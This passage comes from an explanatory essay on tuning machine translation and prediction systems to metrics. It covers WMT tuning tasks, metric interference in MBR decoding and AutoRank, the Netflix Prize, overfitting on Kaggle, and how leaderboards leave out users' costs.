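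WMT held tuning tasks again in 2015 and 2016. *Results of the WMT16 Tuning Shared Task* (Jawaid, Kamran and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2016 task, which used much more training data than the 2015 one. The organisers trained one system for each direction between Czech and English and let participants choose the weights with any metric or method, even by hand. Six research groups submitted 12 sets of weights, and the organisers added two of their own, both tuned to BLEU. One was tuned with MERT, which searches for the weights with the highest metric score. The other was tuned with MIRA, which adjusts the weights until better-scoring candidate translations lead worse ones by a clear margin.

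People compared the outputs, and the organisers turned the comparisons into a score with TrueSkill, a method originally developed for ranking players of online games. These are the results for Czech to English:

| System | Human score | Place by human score | BLEU | Place by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-MIRA | 0.114 | 1 | 22.73 | 3 |
| AFRL | 0.095 | 2 | 22.90 | 2 |
| NRC-NNBLEU | 0.090 | 3 | 23.10 | 1 |
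| NRC-MEANT | 0.073 | 4 | 22.60 | 4 |
| ILLC-UvA-BEER | 0.032 | 5 | 22.46 | 6 |
| BLEU-MERT | 0.000 | 6 | 22.51 | 5 |

For English to Czech, the results of the seven best systems were:

| System | Human score | Place by human score | BLEU | Place by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-MIRA | 0.160 | 1 | 15.12 | 1 |
| ILLC-UvA-BEER | 0.152 | 2 | 14.69 | 5 |
| BLEU-MERT | 0.151 | 3 | 14.93 | 3 |
| AFRL2 | 0.139 | 4 | 14.84 | 4 |
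| AFRL1 | 0.136 | 5 | 15.02 | 2 |
| DCU | 0.134 | 6 | 14.34 | 7 |
| FJFI-PSO | 0.127 | 7 | 14.68 | 6 |

Three more English–Czech systems, all from one university, had BLEU scores of 7.95, 0.82 and 0.20. The judges also ranked them last, with human scores from −0.433 down to −1.327.

The two orders agree moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 for Czech to English and 0.64 for the seven systems above. Including the three failed systems raises the second figure to 0.88, but this overstates how well BLEU ranked the other systems, because the failed ones were easy to identify with BLEU.

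The orders differ partly because people notice things that BLEU misses. For example, ILLC-UvA-BEER, whose weights were tuned to a metric called BEER, ranked fifth on BLEU in the second table, but the judges ranked it second. Chance may account for much of the rest, since BLEU scores spanned less than one point in each table. Jawaid and colleagues say that the human evaluation found very few clear differences between systems. They think the most likely reason is that the underlying models were large and participants could change only a few weights, too few to alter the output much.

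The judges ranked the version tuned to BLEU with MIRA first in both directions. In the Czech–English table, the top and bottom systems were tuned to the same metric and differed only in tuning method, so the method mattered at least as much as the metric.

This partly defends the WMT participants who ticked "Always" in 2017. If they had tuned a system of this kind to one of the other available metrics, the judges would probably not have liked the result any better. But the tuning tasks compared automatic metrics only with each other, so they couldn't show what a team would have gained by adjusting its system to a particular group of users.

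### Letting a metric choose each translation

Neural systems later replaced statistical ones, and learned metrics largely replaced BLEU. A learned metric such as COMET is a neural network trained on human-scored translations to predict the score people would give. It can detect that "should avoid" means much the same as "must not take". Some learned metrics, such as CometKiwi, need only the original text and the translation. Predicting quality without a reference translation is called quality estimation.

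A learned metric can also work inside the translation system, where it picks the output sentence by sentence. One method is quality-estimation re-ranking:

1. The system produces a number of different translations of the same text.
2. The metric scores each one against the original.
3. The system outputs the one with the highest score.

The other common method, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, uses a metric that needs a reference, although the system has no reference at that point. It treats the candidates as references for one another:

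1. The system produces a number of candidates.
2. The metric scores each candidate as if each of the others in turn were the reference.
3. The system averages each candidate's scores and outputs the one with the highest average.

Suppose there are three candidates. The metric gives 0.9 for A with B, 0.6 for A with C and 0.4 for B with C, regardless of order. The averages are 0.75 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.50 for C, so the system outputs A. MBR favours a translation that is broadly similar to the other candidates over an unusual one, which protects against odd mistakes.

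According to the WMT25 findings by Kocmi and colleagues, 11 of the 36 teams reported using minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding and nine mentioned quality estimation. Both methods usually improve translations, but they also choose each sentence because it scores well on the metric.

### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied metric interference, their term for using the same metric, or related ones, both to improve a system and to evaluate it.

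In their main experiment, a translation model with 7 billion parameters produced 20 candidates for each text in the WMT23 test set. The team used MBR with four different metrics to choose among them and scored the results with a larger set of metrics. For comparison, the model also translated each text once in the ordinary way, taking the most likely next word at each step. The table gives some of the results for English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest. BLEURT is another learned metric, and BLEU scores range from 0 to 100.

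| Method of choosing | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest next word | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |
| MBR with BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 44.34 |

Translations selected with COMET or BLEURT scored highest on the metric used to select them. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. By a published rule of thumb, people should prefer a system with that lead more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues say this percentage is probably too high because of interference.

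The lower BLEU scores don't show that the translations got worse, since BLEU also gives lower scores to good paraphrases. To find out how much of the gain was real, the team compared two ways of improving on the 7-billion-parameter model. They either replaced it with a model ten times the size, which had no connection with COMET, or kept it and used COMET to choose among its translations. For each text, they then compared the change in COMET with the change in chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of letters.

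With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of texts. When the translations were chosen by COMET score, this share was about 63%, and in about 33% of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

ChrF is a crude check, so the team also used human scores from WMT24 for English to Chinese. They compared GPT-4 with a system that had used COMET for MBR, measuring each against four systems that had not used COMET. The MBR system's lead on COMET was again larger than its human scores justified. This comparison is less controlled than the first, because the two systems differed in more than their use of COMET.

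### Why a related metric is not a cure

Developers who know about the problem often choose translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. Pombal and colleagues found that this helps only a little if the two metrics are closely related. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual texts have a correlation of 0.75, and choosing translations with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in much the same way as choosing them with COMET, though less strongly. Both metrics are neural networks trained on similar data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

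A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a metric's score for a translation is the sum of three parts: the translation's true quality, an error that the metric shares with its relatives and an error of its own. Suppose also that the three parts are independent, follow a normal distribution and vary equally, with a standard deviation of one point. A system that picks the best of 20 candidates by this metric will on average gain:

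- 3.2 points on the metric that did the choosing
- 2.2 points on a related metric with the same shared error
- 1.1 points in true quality

The gain measured by the related metric is closer to the real gain but still twice as large. A team that tunes this way does still get better translations. This fits the earlier studies that Pombal and colleagues cite, in which people preferred translations chosen with such metrics.

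Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. When the team used one, Prometheus 2, to choose Chinese-to-English translations, the average Prometheus 2 rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Using a metric earlier in development distorted the evaluation less. The team trained small models on 80,000 examples that different metrics had picked from a pool of 10 million. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected, which made it hard to tell which selection was best. But nearly all the metrics, including BLEU, scored models trained on selected data above one trained on a random sample.

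Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MintAdjust. It learns to predict a metric's score from the scores of many other metrics, training on translations from systems that did not use that metric. For a system that did use the metric, MintAdjust replaces the actual score with the predicted one. If COMET gives a translation 90 but the predicted score is 86, the corrected score is 86.

MintAdjust ranked systems and individual translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs when tested on WMT24 translations that people had judged. It also did better than AutoRank, the combination of metrics WMT's organisers were using. But to use it, an organiser has to know which metric each team used, and it can't remove an error that all the other metrics share.

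### WMT25 ranked twice

At WMT24, a system called Unbabel-Tower70B ranked first on automatic metrics in every language, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, thought the likely reason was that the team had used COMET for MBR decoding and the organisers had also used it in the automatic ranking.

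For WMT25, the organisers combined two language-model judges and three learned metrics into AutoRank to make it harder to game. Kocmi and colleagues still warned in the preliminary ranking that AutoRank might favour systems that used re-ranking or minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Bilingual annotators later marked errors in translations from about 18 systems per language pair and scored each passage from 0 to 100. Two pairs used a different procedure based on error counts.

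The table shows some of the results for English to Japanese. The places are among the 18 machine systems that people judged.

| System | Place on AutoRank | Place with people | Human score | Reported use of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 | 79.9 | as a reward in training |
| In2x | 2 | 12 | 77.8 | MBR |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 85.8 | none reported |
| Wenyiil | 5 | 4 | 84.4 | MBR and quality estimation |
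| KIKIS | 6 | 13 (tied) | 76.2 | none reported |
| Algharb | 7 | 2 | 85.7 | MBR and quality estimation |
| Mistral Medium | 10 | 3 | 84.8 | none reported |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose team trained a 7-billion-parameter model, came first on AutoRank in every language pair but one. Its training rewarded translations that scored well on a version of XCOMET and with a language-model judge. AutoRank included a smaller version of XCOMET and the same kind of judge running on other language models. The organisers suggest that this overlap may explain the discrepancy. Pombal and colleagues warn about this situation, in which the evaluation metrics differ from the training metrics but are closely related to them.

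Re-ranking is a poor predictor of which systems placed lower with the human judges than on AutoRank. Eight of the 18 systems reported using MBR. Five of those eight placed higher with the judges, though three of them by only one place. Two placed lower and one stayed where it was. KIKIS, which reported using neither MBR nor quality estimation, fell seven places. In English to Chinese, Algharb, which used both, rose from fourth to first.

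Shy-hunyuan-MT was also a very good system. It came second in English to Chinese with a score of 88.2, while the human translation scored 82.1. In ten language pairs, it was the best entry in WMT's track for smaller, openly available systems. The metrics exaggerated its lead, but it would be hard to argue that training with them had improved only its metric scores.

English to Egyptian Arabic shows a more serious failure:

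| System | AutoRank (1 is best) | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |

Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Metrics that don't take the target language as input would probably not detect this. In the preliminary ranking, the GPT-4.1 judge, which was given the target language, scored Command A at 80 and Shy-hunyuan-MT at 75. Human evaluators put the two systems in the same order but with a much larger gap. The learned metrics all scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher.

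Tuning can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had prepared AyaExpanse-8B, a general language model that the organisers added for comparison, for the competition, yet human judges gave it only 2.0. The metrics could not detect the dialect, so a team that relied on them could not tell that its system was getting the dialect wrong.

The organisers also used AutoRank to decide which systems people would judge. In Egyptian Arabic, Command A got the last human-evaluation slot open to systems of its size, then came second among the machine systems. If its automatic score had been slightly lower, no annotator would have read its translations, and AutoRank would have been its official result. This selection rule gave teams a good reason to tune to automatic metrics even if they cared only about the human ranking.

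### Changes at WMT26

WMT's plans for 2026 removed most of this incentive. The organisers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. People would judge every system except obviously broken ones, and the evaluation would compare systems more directly. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper with "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" in its title.

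WMT also brought the task a little closer to real use by adding instructions to the texts. A system might have to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or translate the text inside a web page without breaking the code. Ignoring the instruction counts as a translation error, so a team that tunes to this evaluation has to handle some of what customers ask for.

Teams still need automatic scores to develop their systems, and the older learned metrics may no longer be much help. Wu and colleagues tested several of them, along with other possible judges, on WMT25 translations. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 0 for random ordering and 1 for perfect agreement with people. The best learned metric reached only 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian. A score of 0.05 means ordering about 53 pairs in 100 correctly. The language model they eventually used as a judge reached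 0.22 and 0.31.

One possible reason is that many of the WMT25 teams had already used such metrics to remove detectable mistakes, leaving mostly those that the metrics could not detect. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and the high quality of the translations may be enough to explain the result.

Training a system on a language-model judge's scores can also make some translations worse. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's WMT26 entry, whose main author is also one of the task's organisers. After one stage of training in which a language-model judge supplied the reward, the average score on WMT25 texts barely moved, from 80.1 to 80.0, and translations into a few less common languages got worse because the judge was weak in them. The team fixed this with a further round of training aimed at those languages, which raised the average to 81.8.

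These scores may be too favourable, because they come from the same kind of automatic judge that the team used to select some of its training data. On WMT26 texts, Cohere's system scored 83.6 with this judge, and Google Translate scored 68.2. On an expanded set of WMT24 texts, scored with a different metric, XCOMET, Google Translate was slightly ahead, by 80.8 to 80.6.

### What human evaluation leaves out

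Human evaluation is the best evidence WMT has on whether a translation is accurate and reads well. Annotators immediately noticed that output meant to be in Egyptian Arabic was in the wrong dialect, which five automatic metrics together had failed to detect. But annotators can disagree, and they are not the translation's eventual users.

In WMT25, annotators' scores for the same translations had a correlation of only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese. Much of this disagreement averages out over the several hundred scores each system receives, but small gaps in the final ranking still mean little. Annotators also varied in speed. The two for English–Ukrainian averaged 23 seconds per passage, or 0.3 seconds per word of the original, which is about the normal speed for reading one text, although they had to compare two and mark the errors.

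The right score can also depend on how the translation will be used. Serbian has two alphabets, and WMT25 asked for Cyrillic. Some systems wrote in the Latin alphabet, and annotators gave such passages anything from 10 to 90 points. A publisher who needs Cyrillic might reject the translation, while most Serbian readers would have no trouble with it. Both views are reasonable, and the official score combines them.

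A researcher with translation experience later re-examined 40 of the Serbian documents and marked especially natural phrasing as well as errors. GemTrans, which came only in the middle of the official ranking, had the most natural phrasing of the nine translations examined, including the human one, but it also made a fair number of grammatical errors. Someone planning to correct the translation before publishing it might well prefer GemTrans to a more accurate but stiffer system.

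The test texts also differ from those in ordinary translation work. For several kinds of text, the organisers deliberately picked difficult documents, then had people judge the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. This makes it easier to rank systems, but a customer with simple texts might hardly notice the difference between first and tenth place.

The annotators also did not see what a translation cost. Translating the main WMT25 test set cost about $251 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $5 with Mistral Medium, although Mistral Medium left out four language pairs. In English to Japanese, the two were one point apart. A company with millions of pages to translate would probably choose Mistral Medium, even though it came third.

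Two WMT26 teams gave different weight to how much computation a translation takes. Wu and colleagues ran 142 comparisons for every text to choose among their 16 candidate translations. This is a reasonable way to compete when only the final translation counts, but few translation services could do it for every paragraph. Cohere's team made speed a main aim because customers need it. Their slower version, which checked and revised its translations, scored 84.4 with their automatic judge on WMT26 texts, compared with 83.6 for the faster one. They submitted the faster version, without MBR.

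## The Netflix Prize and Kaggle: what leaderboard gains were worth afterwards

Outsiders rarely learn what happened to a winning translation system after the competition. More is known about the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, because Netflix later explained which of the contestants' methods it had used and why. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions for companies and universities, offers a different kind of evidence, because it records two scores for every submission and hides one until the competition ends.

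In these records, leaderboard gains mostly hold up on fresh data of the same kind. Whether they are worth having in a product is a separate question, which depends on the user and can't be answered from the scores alone.

### What the Netflix Prize measured

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. According to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Netflix Prize*, people who weren't using the service would cancel, and Netflix had data showing that better personal recommendations kept more customers.

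Netflix gave teams about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to 18,000 films, and asked them to predict another 2.8 million ratings that it withheld (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*).

The metric was root mean squared error (RMSE). To calculate it, take the difference between each predicted and actual rating, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root. Lower is better. Suppose two systems predict one viewer's ratings of four films:

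| | Actual rating | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Film 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Film 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Film 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| RMSE | | 0.39 | 0.79 |

System A is wrong by 0.6 and 0.5 stars on the first two films and exactly right on the others. Its squared errors add up to 0.61 and average 0.1525, and the square root of that average, the RMSE, is 0.39. System B's RMSE is twice as large, mainly because it predicts ratings a full star too high for two films the viewer dislikes. But if the service can recommend only one film, B is the better system, because it ranks the viewer's favourite first. RMSE counts an error on a film nobody would recommend as heavily as the same error on a likely favourite.

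Netflix knew that it had simplified the problem. Amatriain (2013), who worked there when he wrote *Big & Personal*, calls RMSE a proxy that was easier to evaluate and quantify than recommendation quality. The choice was defensible. Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, argued during the contest that even a 1% reduction in RMSE made a significant difference to the ten films ranked highest for a customer.

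### Whether the gain was real

Netflix split the withheld ratings at random into two halves and didn't tell teams which ratings were in which. The leaderboard showed scores on one half, while the prize depended on the other. Feuerverger and colleagues give the results:

| | Public half | Hidden half |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
| Winning system | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |
| Improvement | 10.09% | 10.06% |

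Cinematch and the winning system both did slightly worse on the hidden half, probably because those ratings were a little harder to predict. The winner lost only 0.0002 more than Cinematch did, out of a gain of 0.096, so practically all of the improvement carried over to the hidden ratings, even after almost three years of leaderboard feedback.

The order of the top two teams meant much less. The runner-up, The Ensemble, was ahead on the public half with 0.8553 and tied on the hidden half to the four decimal places that counted. It lost because it submitted 20 minutes later.

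### The methods Netflix used and the blend it left out

Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) explain in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that the winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, formed from three earlier teams and described its solution in three documents. In another of these documents, *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Koren (2009) says that the final system included all the predictors from the team's 2008 report, along with newer ones.

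Such a system, called a blend, combines the predictions of many models, typically as a weighted average. If one model predicts a rating 0.4 stars too high and another predicts it 0.2 too low, their plain average is only 0.1 too high. Adding a model that makes different mistakes can therefore help a little, and RMSE does not measure how many models a blend contains.

The returns diminished quickly. *bellkor algorithm overview*, a 2008 blog post, quotes figures from the report of the team that won an interim prize in 2007 with a blend of 107 results. The table combines these figures with Amatriain's for two single methods. Improvements are measured against Cinematch's score on the public half.

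| System | RMSE | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.8990 | 5.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| Those two blended | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| 3 results from the 2007 blend | 0.8793 | 7.6% |
| 11 results from the 2007 blend | 0.875 | 8% |
| All 107 results | 0.871 | 8.4% |
| Final blend of 2009, with hundreds of models | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

Matrix factorisation describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a type of neural network that learns which ratings tend to occur together. Netflix put both into service after adapting them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and customers who kept adding new ones.

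These two methods alone achieved about three quarters of the final improvement. The 2007 winners wrote that far fewer than 107 results were necessary and recommended looking for substantially different approaches instead of refining a single one.

Netflix also evaluated some of the new methods in the 2009 blend and decided against using them. Amatriain says the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work, and the company had shifted its focus away from predicting ratings. This is the company's own account, and he describes a measurement of accuracy, not a trial with customers. The final blend might have pleased customers slightly more, but Netflix judged that finding out wasn't worth the effort.

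The last few points took so much effort partly because people rate films inconsistently. Someone who gives a film four stars today might give it three next month, and no system can predict that. Amatriain notes that the limit this inconsistency puts on accuracy was fairly close to the prize threshold.

Netflix got good value from the contest, though the case is often told as a story of waste. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) report in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings. Netflix had paid $1.1 million in prizes, including two interim awards of $50,000, for the work of more than 50,000 contestants. The winners of the 2007 interim award reported over 2,000 hours of work, which comes to less than $25 an hour, and most contestants earned nothing. Much of the wasted effort was therefore the contestants', though they learned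 and published a lot about blending and matrix factorisation.

The contest also created a privacy risk that the leaderboard scores did not reflect. Researchers showed that it might be possible to identify some customers from the supposedly anonymous ratings, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest because it feared legal consequences.

### How the application moved away from the metric

Star ratings made more sense for DVDs than for streaming. When Netflix sent discs by post, a rating was the main sign that a customer had watched one. With streaming, the company could see what people played, when they stopped and which recommendations they ignored. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that Netflix learned from this data much better ways to help people find something to watch than focusing on films with high predicted ratings.

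Predicted ratings became one of many inputs to Netflix's rankings. Amatriain gives a simple ranking formula, a weighted sum of a film's popularity and its predicted rating, and says that other information improved the ranking greatly. Netflix eventually announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that it was replacing star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, so it no longer collected the ratings that contestants had spent three years learning to predict.

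Contestants could hardly have foreseen this. A metric that suits an application well enough when a competition opens can fit it badly a few years later, however careful the participants are.

By 2015, Netflix judged a new algorithm mainly by whether it kept people subscribing and watching. It assigned members at random to different versions of the service, usually for two to six months, and compared the groups. Intuition did not reliably predict the results. For people who had watched "House of Cards", one list of similar titles looked more relevant, partly because it included the original version of the series, but a list that gave more weight to popular titles did better in the test.

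Such tests are too slow and too large for a public competition. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, if half the members in a test stay subscribed, Netflix needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference in retention of 0.1 percentage points. Netflix had 65 million members at the time, enough for about 32 such groups unless tests overlapped. A contest with thousands of teams needs a metric that is easier to measure, and any such metric will miss some of what these tests capture.

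Netflix had the same difficulty in its own development work. To try out many versions of an algorithm quickly, its engineers used past data to check whether each version would have ranked highly the videos that members went on to play. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found these checks less predictive of tests with real members than they would have liked. Members had chosen from what the old algorithm showed them, so a very different algorithm could look worse than it was.

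The gap persisted with newer methods. In *Deep learning for recommender systems*, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) report that even very large improvements on past data did not always carry over to tests with Netflix members, and that the company had to develop metrics that matched those tests better. Netflix's engineers, who wanted only to improve the product, had also been tuning to an imperfect metric. Unlike most participants in a shared task, they could check the result with users before relying on it.

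### What Kaggle's hidden scores show

The Netflix Prize is a single contest. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting to the test set in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits each competition's test set into a public and a private part and, as in the Netflix Prize, doesn't tell participants which examples are in which. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores decide the winner.

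Participants have plenty of opportunity to overfit to Kaggle's public leaderboard, which shows each participant's highest score (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). If much of that score were luck, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off.

Roelofs and colleagues found almost no overfitting in the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the share of correct answers. Public and private scores rose together in all but one, whose organisers confirmed that they had not split the data purely at random, so its two parts were not comparable. The 86 competitions with other metrics looked similar, although the team couldn't separate overfitting from chance as carefully with the available data.

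The team then looked at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In an insurance competition with almost 25,000 submissions, the top submissions scored about one percentage point worse on the private data than on the public data. In a speech-recognition competition with a similar number of submissions, they scored about a point better on the private data, which overfitting can't explain. In the largest competition, with over 35,000 submissions, the two scores were nearly the same.

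A more sensitive statistical test did find larger gaps than chance alone would be expected to produce, particularly among the top submissions. But the insurance competition had 198,856 test examples, enough to make even a trivial gap statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that some overfitting may have occurred, but too little to invalidate the results.

Five of the accuracy competitions had larger average gaps. One was the competition with the faulty split, one drew all its data from seven people, and the other three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples. The team sets these five aside as outliers. That is reasonable for a study of typical Kaggle competitions, but less reassuring for organisers who can only assemble a small test set.

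Luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard more when the test set is small. If a system is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 4.2 percentage points with 90 test examples and 0.4 with 10,000. By a rough calculation, the luckiest of 100 equally good systems with independent errors would look about 10 points better than it is on the small test set and 1 point better on the large one. Real submissions make many of the same mistakes, so the true figures should be lower.

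Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Many shared tasks have fewer. The SemEval polarisation task, for example, had about 1,500 test texts per language, though its tight limit on uploads during the test phase gave teams few chances to get a high score by luck.

Individual teams can still overfit badly enough to lose places. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, with close to 2,000 participants. One team led the public leaderboard but came eighth in the final ranking. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. Roelofs and colleagues did not include this competition in the 120 they studied because it used a specialised metric.

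Changes in rank can also make overfitting look worse than it is. If hundreds of teams are within a fraction of a point of each other, random differences between the two parts of the test set will reshuffle them even if nobody has overfitted. This is why Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, compares the agents with the private leaderboard because it found that submissions sometimes overfit the public one, which is a sensible precaution even if the problem is usually small.

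The Kaggle study covers only competitions in which systems predict a category. Roelofs and colleagues left open whether overfitting is worse when systems predict a quantity. The Netflix Prize asked for quantities, and its scores held up very well, but it also had 1.4 million ratings in each half of the test set.

### Rankings carry over better than scores

A private test set comes from the same source as the public one, so it can't show how a system will do on data from other sources. Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle study, reviews the evidence on this question in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The evidence comes mainly from image recognition, where researchers tuned their systems to the same few public test sets for years.

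The best known of these is ImageNet. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a much smaller data set of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Despite this heavy use, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on many other data sets.

Researchers also built ImageNot, a data set made from noisy web material and meant to be as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main model designs from the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

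The scores did not carry over to other data sets, since a model's accuracy can change a good deal even between similar ones. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of a benchmark is the ranking of models rather than their scores. A company shouldn't expect a model with a reported accuracy of 90% to reach 90% on its own pictures, but it has good reason to try that model before one that scored 80%.

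The designs kept their ranking on ImageNot when researchers retrained them on the new data. That helps a company that will train a system on its own examples, but it is weaker evidence about a finished system that the company would use unchanged. Hardt also warns that rankings of language models are less stable, partly because outsiders don't know how much each model was trained on material like the test.

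Together, these results make the strongest case for competitions. Thousands of people with money and reputation at stake tuned to a metric as hard as they could, and most of their gains held up on data they had never been scored on. In image recognition, the better designs also stayed better on quite different pictures. A participant who ticked "Always" in the 2017 survey could fairly say that tuning had made their system better at the task as the organisers had defined it, which also benefits users when the metric suits the application.

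But hidden data can't reveal a fault in the metric, because the organisers score it with the same formula. Spam-filter setting A would probably win on a hidden set of mail too. A ranking can carry over from one collection of pictures to another, but the 2018 comparison of parsers showed that it may not carry over from one use to another. The Netflix winner kept almost all of its gain on hidden ratings, yet Netflix decided not to use it.

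### The costs a leaderboard leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use economics to explain how a real improvement can fail to benefit users. They compare the utility, or benefit, that a user gets from a model with the utility implied by a leaderboard, treating the leaderboard as if it were a customer that cared only about rank. If the two matched, the top model would be the best choice for everyone. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky identify three differences:

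- A gain in accuracy counts on the leaderboard only if it moves the model up a place, while a user can benefit from any gain.
- Most leaderboards treat the cost of running a model as zero, although users have to pay for computing, wait for answers and find room for the model.
- A leaderboard gives no credit for coping with unusual inputs or for working equally well for different groups of people, unless the test happens to measure these.

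In a hypothetical case, a company is choosing between two systems for sorting customers' messages by topic. One message in ten is in a regional dialect.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 92% | 89% |
| Accuracy on standard language | 94% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy on dialect | 74% | 87.2% |
| Computing cost per 1,000 messages | $4.00 | $0.30 |
| Time per message | 0.9 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

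A leaderboard would put A first. Suppose that each wrongly sorted message costs the company 5 cents of an employee's time. The total costs per 1,000 messages are:

- system A: 80 errors × $0.05 + $4.00 = $8.00
- system B: 110 errors × $0.05 + $0.30 = $5.80

B is cheaper although it makes more mistakes. A avoids 30 errors for an extra $3.70, so the two systems cost the same when an error costs about 12 cents. If an error costs a dollar, A is clearly better, at $84.00 against $110.30 for B. Neither system is best for every company, and a company can't tell from the accuracy figures which one it needs.

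Speed and fairness can override the calculation. A is too slow for a live chat service that has to respond within a fifth of a second. A company that cares about customers who write in dialect might also reject A, because it gets 26% of their messages wrong, twice B's error rate.

In this example, rewarding only rank would also favor a smaller saving over a larger one. If B's developers raised its accuracy from 89% to 91%, the company would save another dollar per 1,000 messages, but B would still be second. If A had a rival at 92.05%, A's developers could regain first place by raising its accuracy from 92% to 92.1%, which would save the company 5 cents per 1,000 messages.

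Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that this affects which models people build. In their example, a simple model gets 78% on a task, a somewhat larger one gets 81%, and the best, which is very large, gets 92%. Many users might be happy with a small model that gets 85%, but a team that built one would gain nothing on the leaderboard. They note that most models on the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, were large and scored above 85%.

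The Netflix Prize had a similar threshold. Winning the million dollars required a 10% improvement, so 9.9% would not have been enough. Teams therefore had good reason to add hundreds of models to reach 10%, although Netflix got most of the practical benefit from two models.

This opinion paper's argument is stronger on incentives than on outcomes. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that people build efficient models anyway because users want them. DistilBERT, a reduced version of a popular language model, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the original and kept 97% of its measured performance. Companies also don't have to choose the top model, and the product teams interviewed in 2024 ran further checks before adopting a model. The larger risk is that fewer people build the model a company needs, because no competition would reward them for it.

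Their main proposal is that leaderboards should require teams to report properties such as model size, speed and energy use. Users could then set their own weights and rank the models again. For a group with similar needs, an organiser could estimate the weights by asking, for example, how much people would pay to cut the response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. The organiser could also infer the weights from the models people already use, but developers seldom publish usage figures, and people may choose a model without knowing the alternatives.

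Reporting the resources each system needs would help someone choose between two systems, but it might do less to change what participants build. The SNLI leaderboard already listed each model's size without counting it in the ranking, and most of the models were still large.

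## Language-model leaderboards and coding benchmarks since 2025

Leaderboards for large language models resemble shared tasks, but most of the leading entrants are companies that sell the models they enter. These leaderboards have no closing date, so a company can enter again whenever it has a new model and announce a good score on the day the model goes on sale. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that investors now judge billions of dollars of investment partly by one such leaderboard.

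No survey appears to have asked these companies whether they tune to the metric or to the application, so the evidence is what they did and how well their models work for users. A low score can hurt a model's chances of being adopted, since the 2024 interviews suggested that companies use scores more to reject models than to choose them.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

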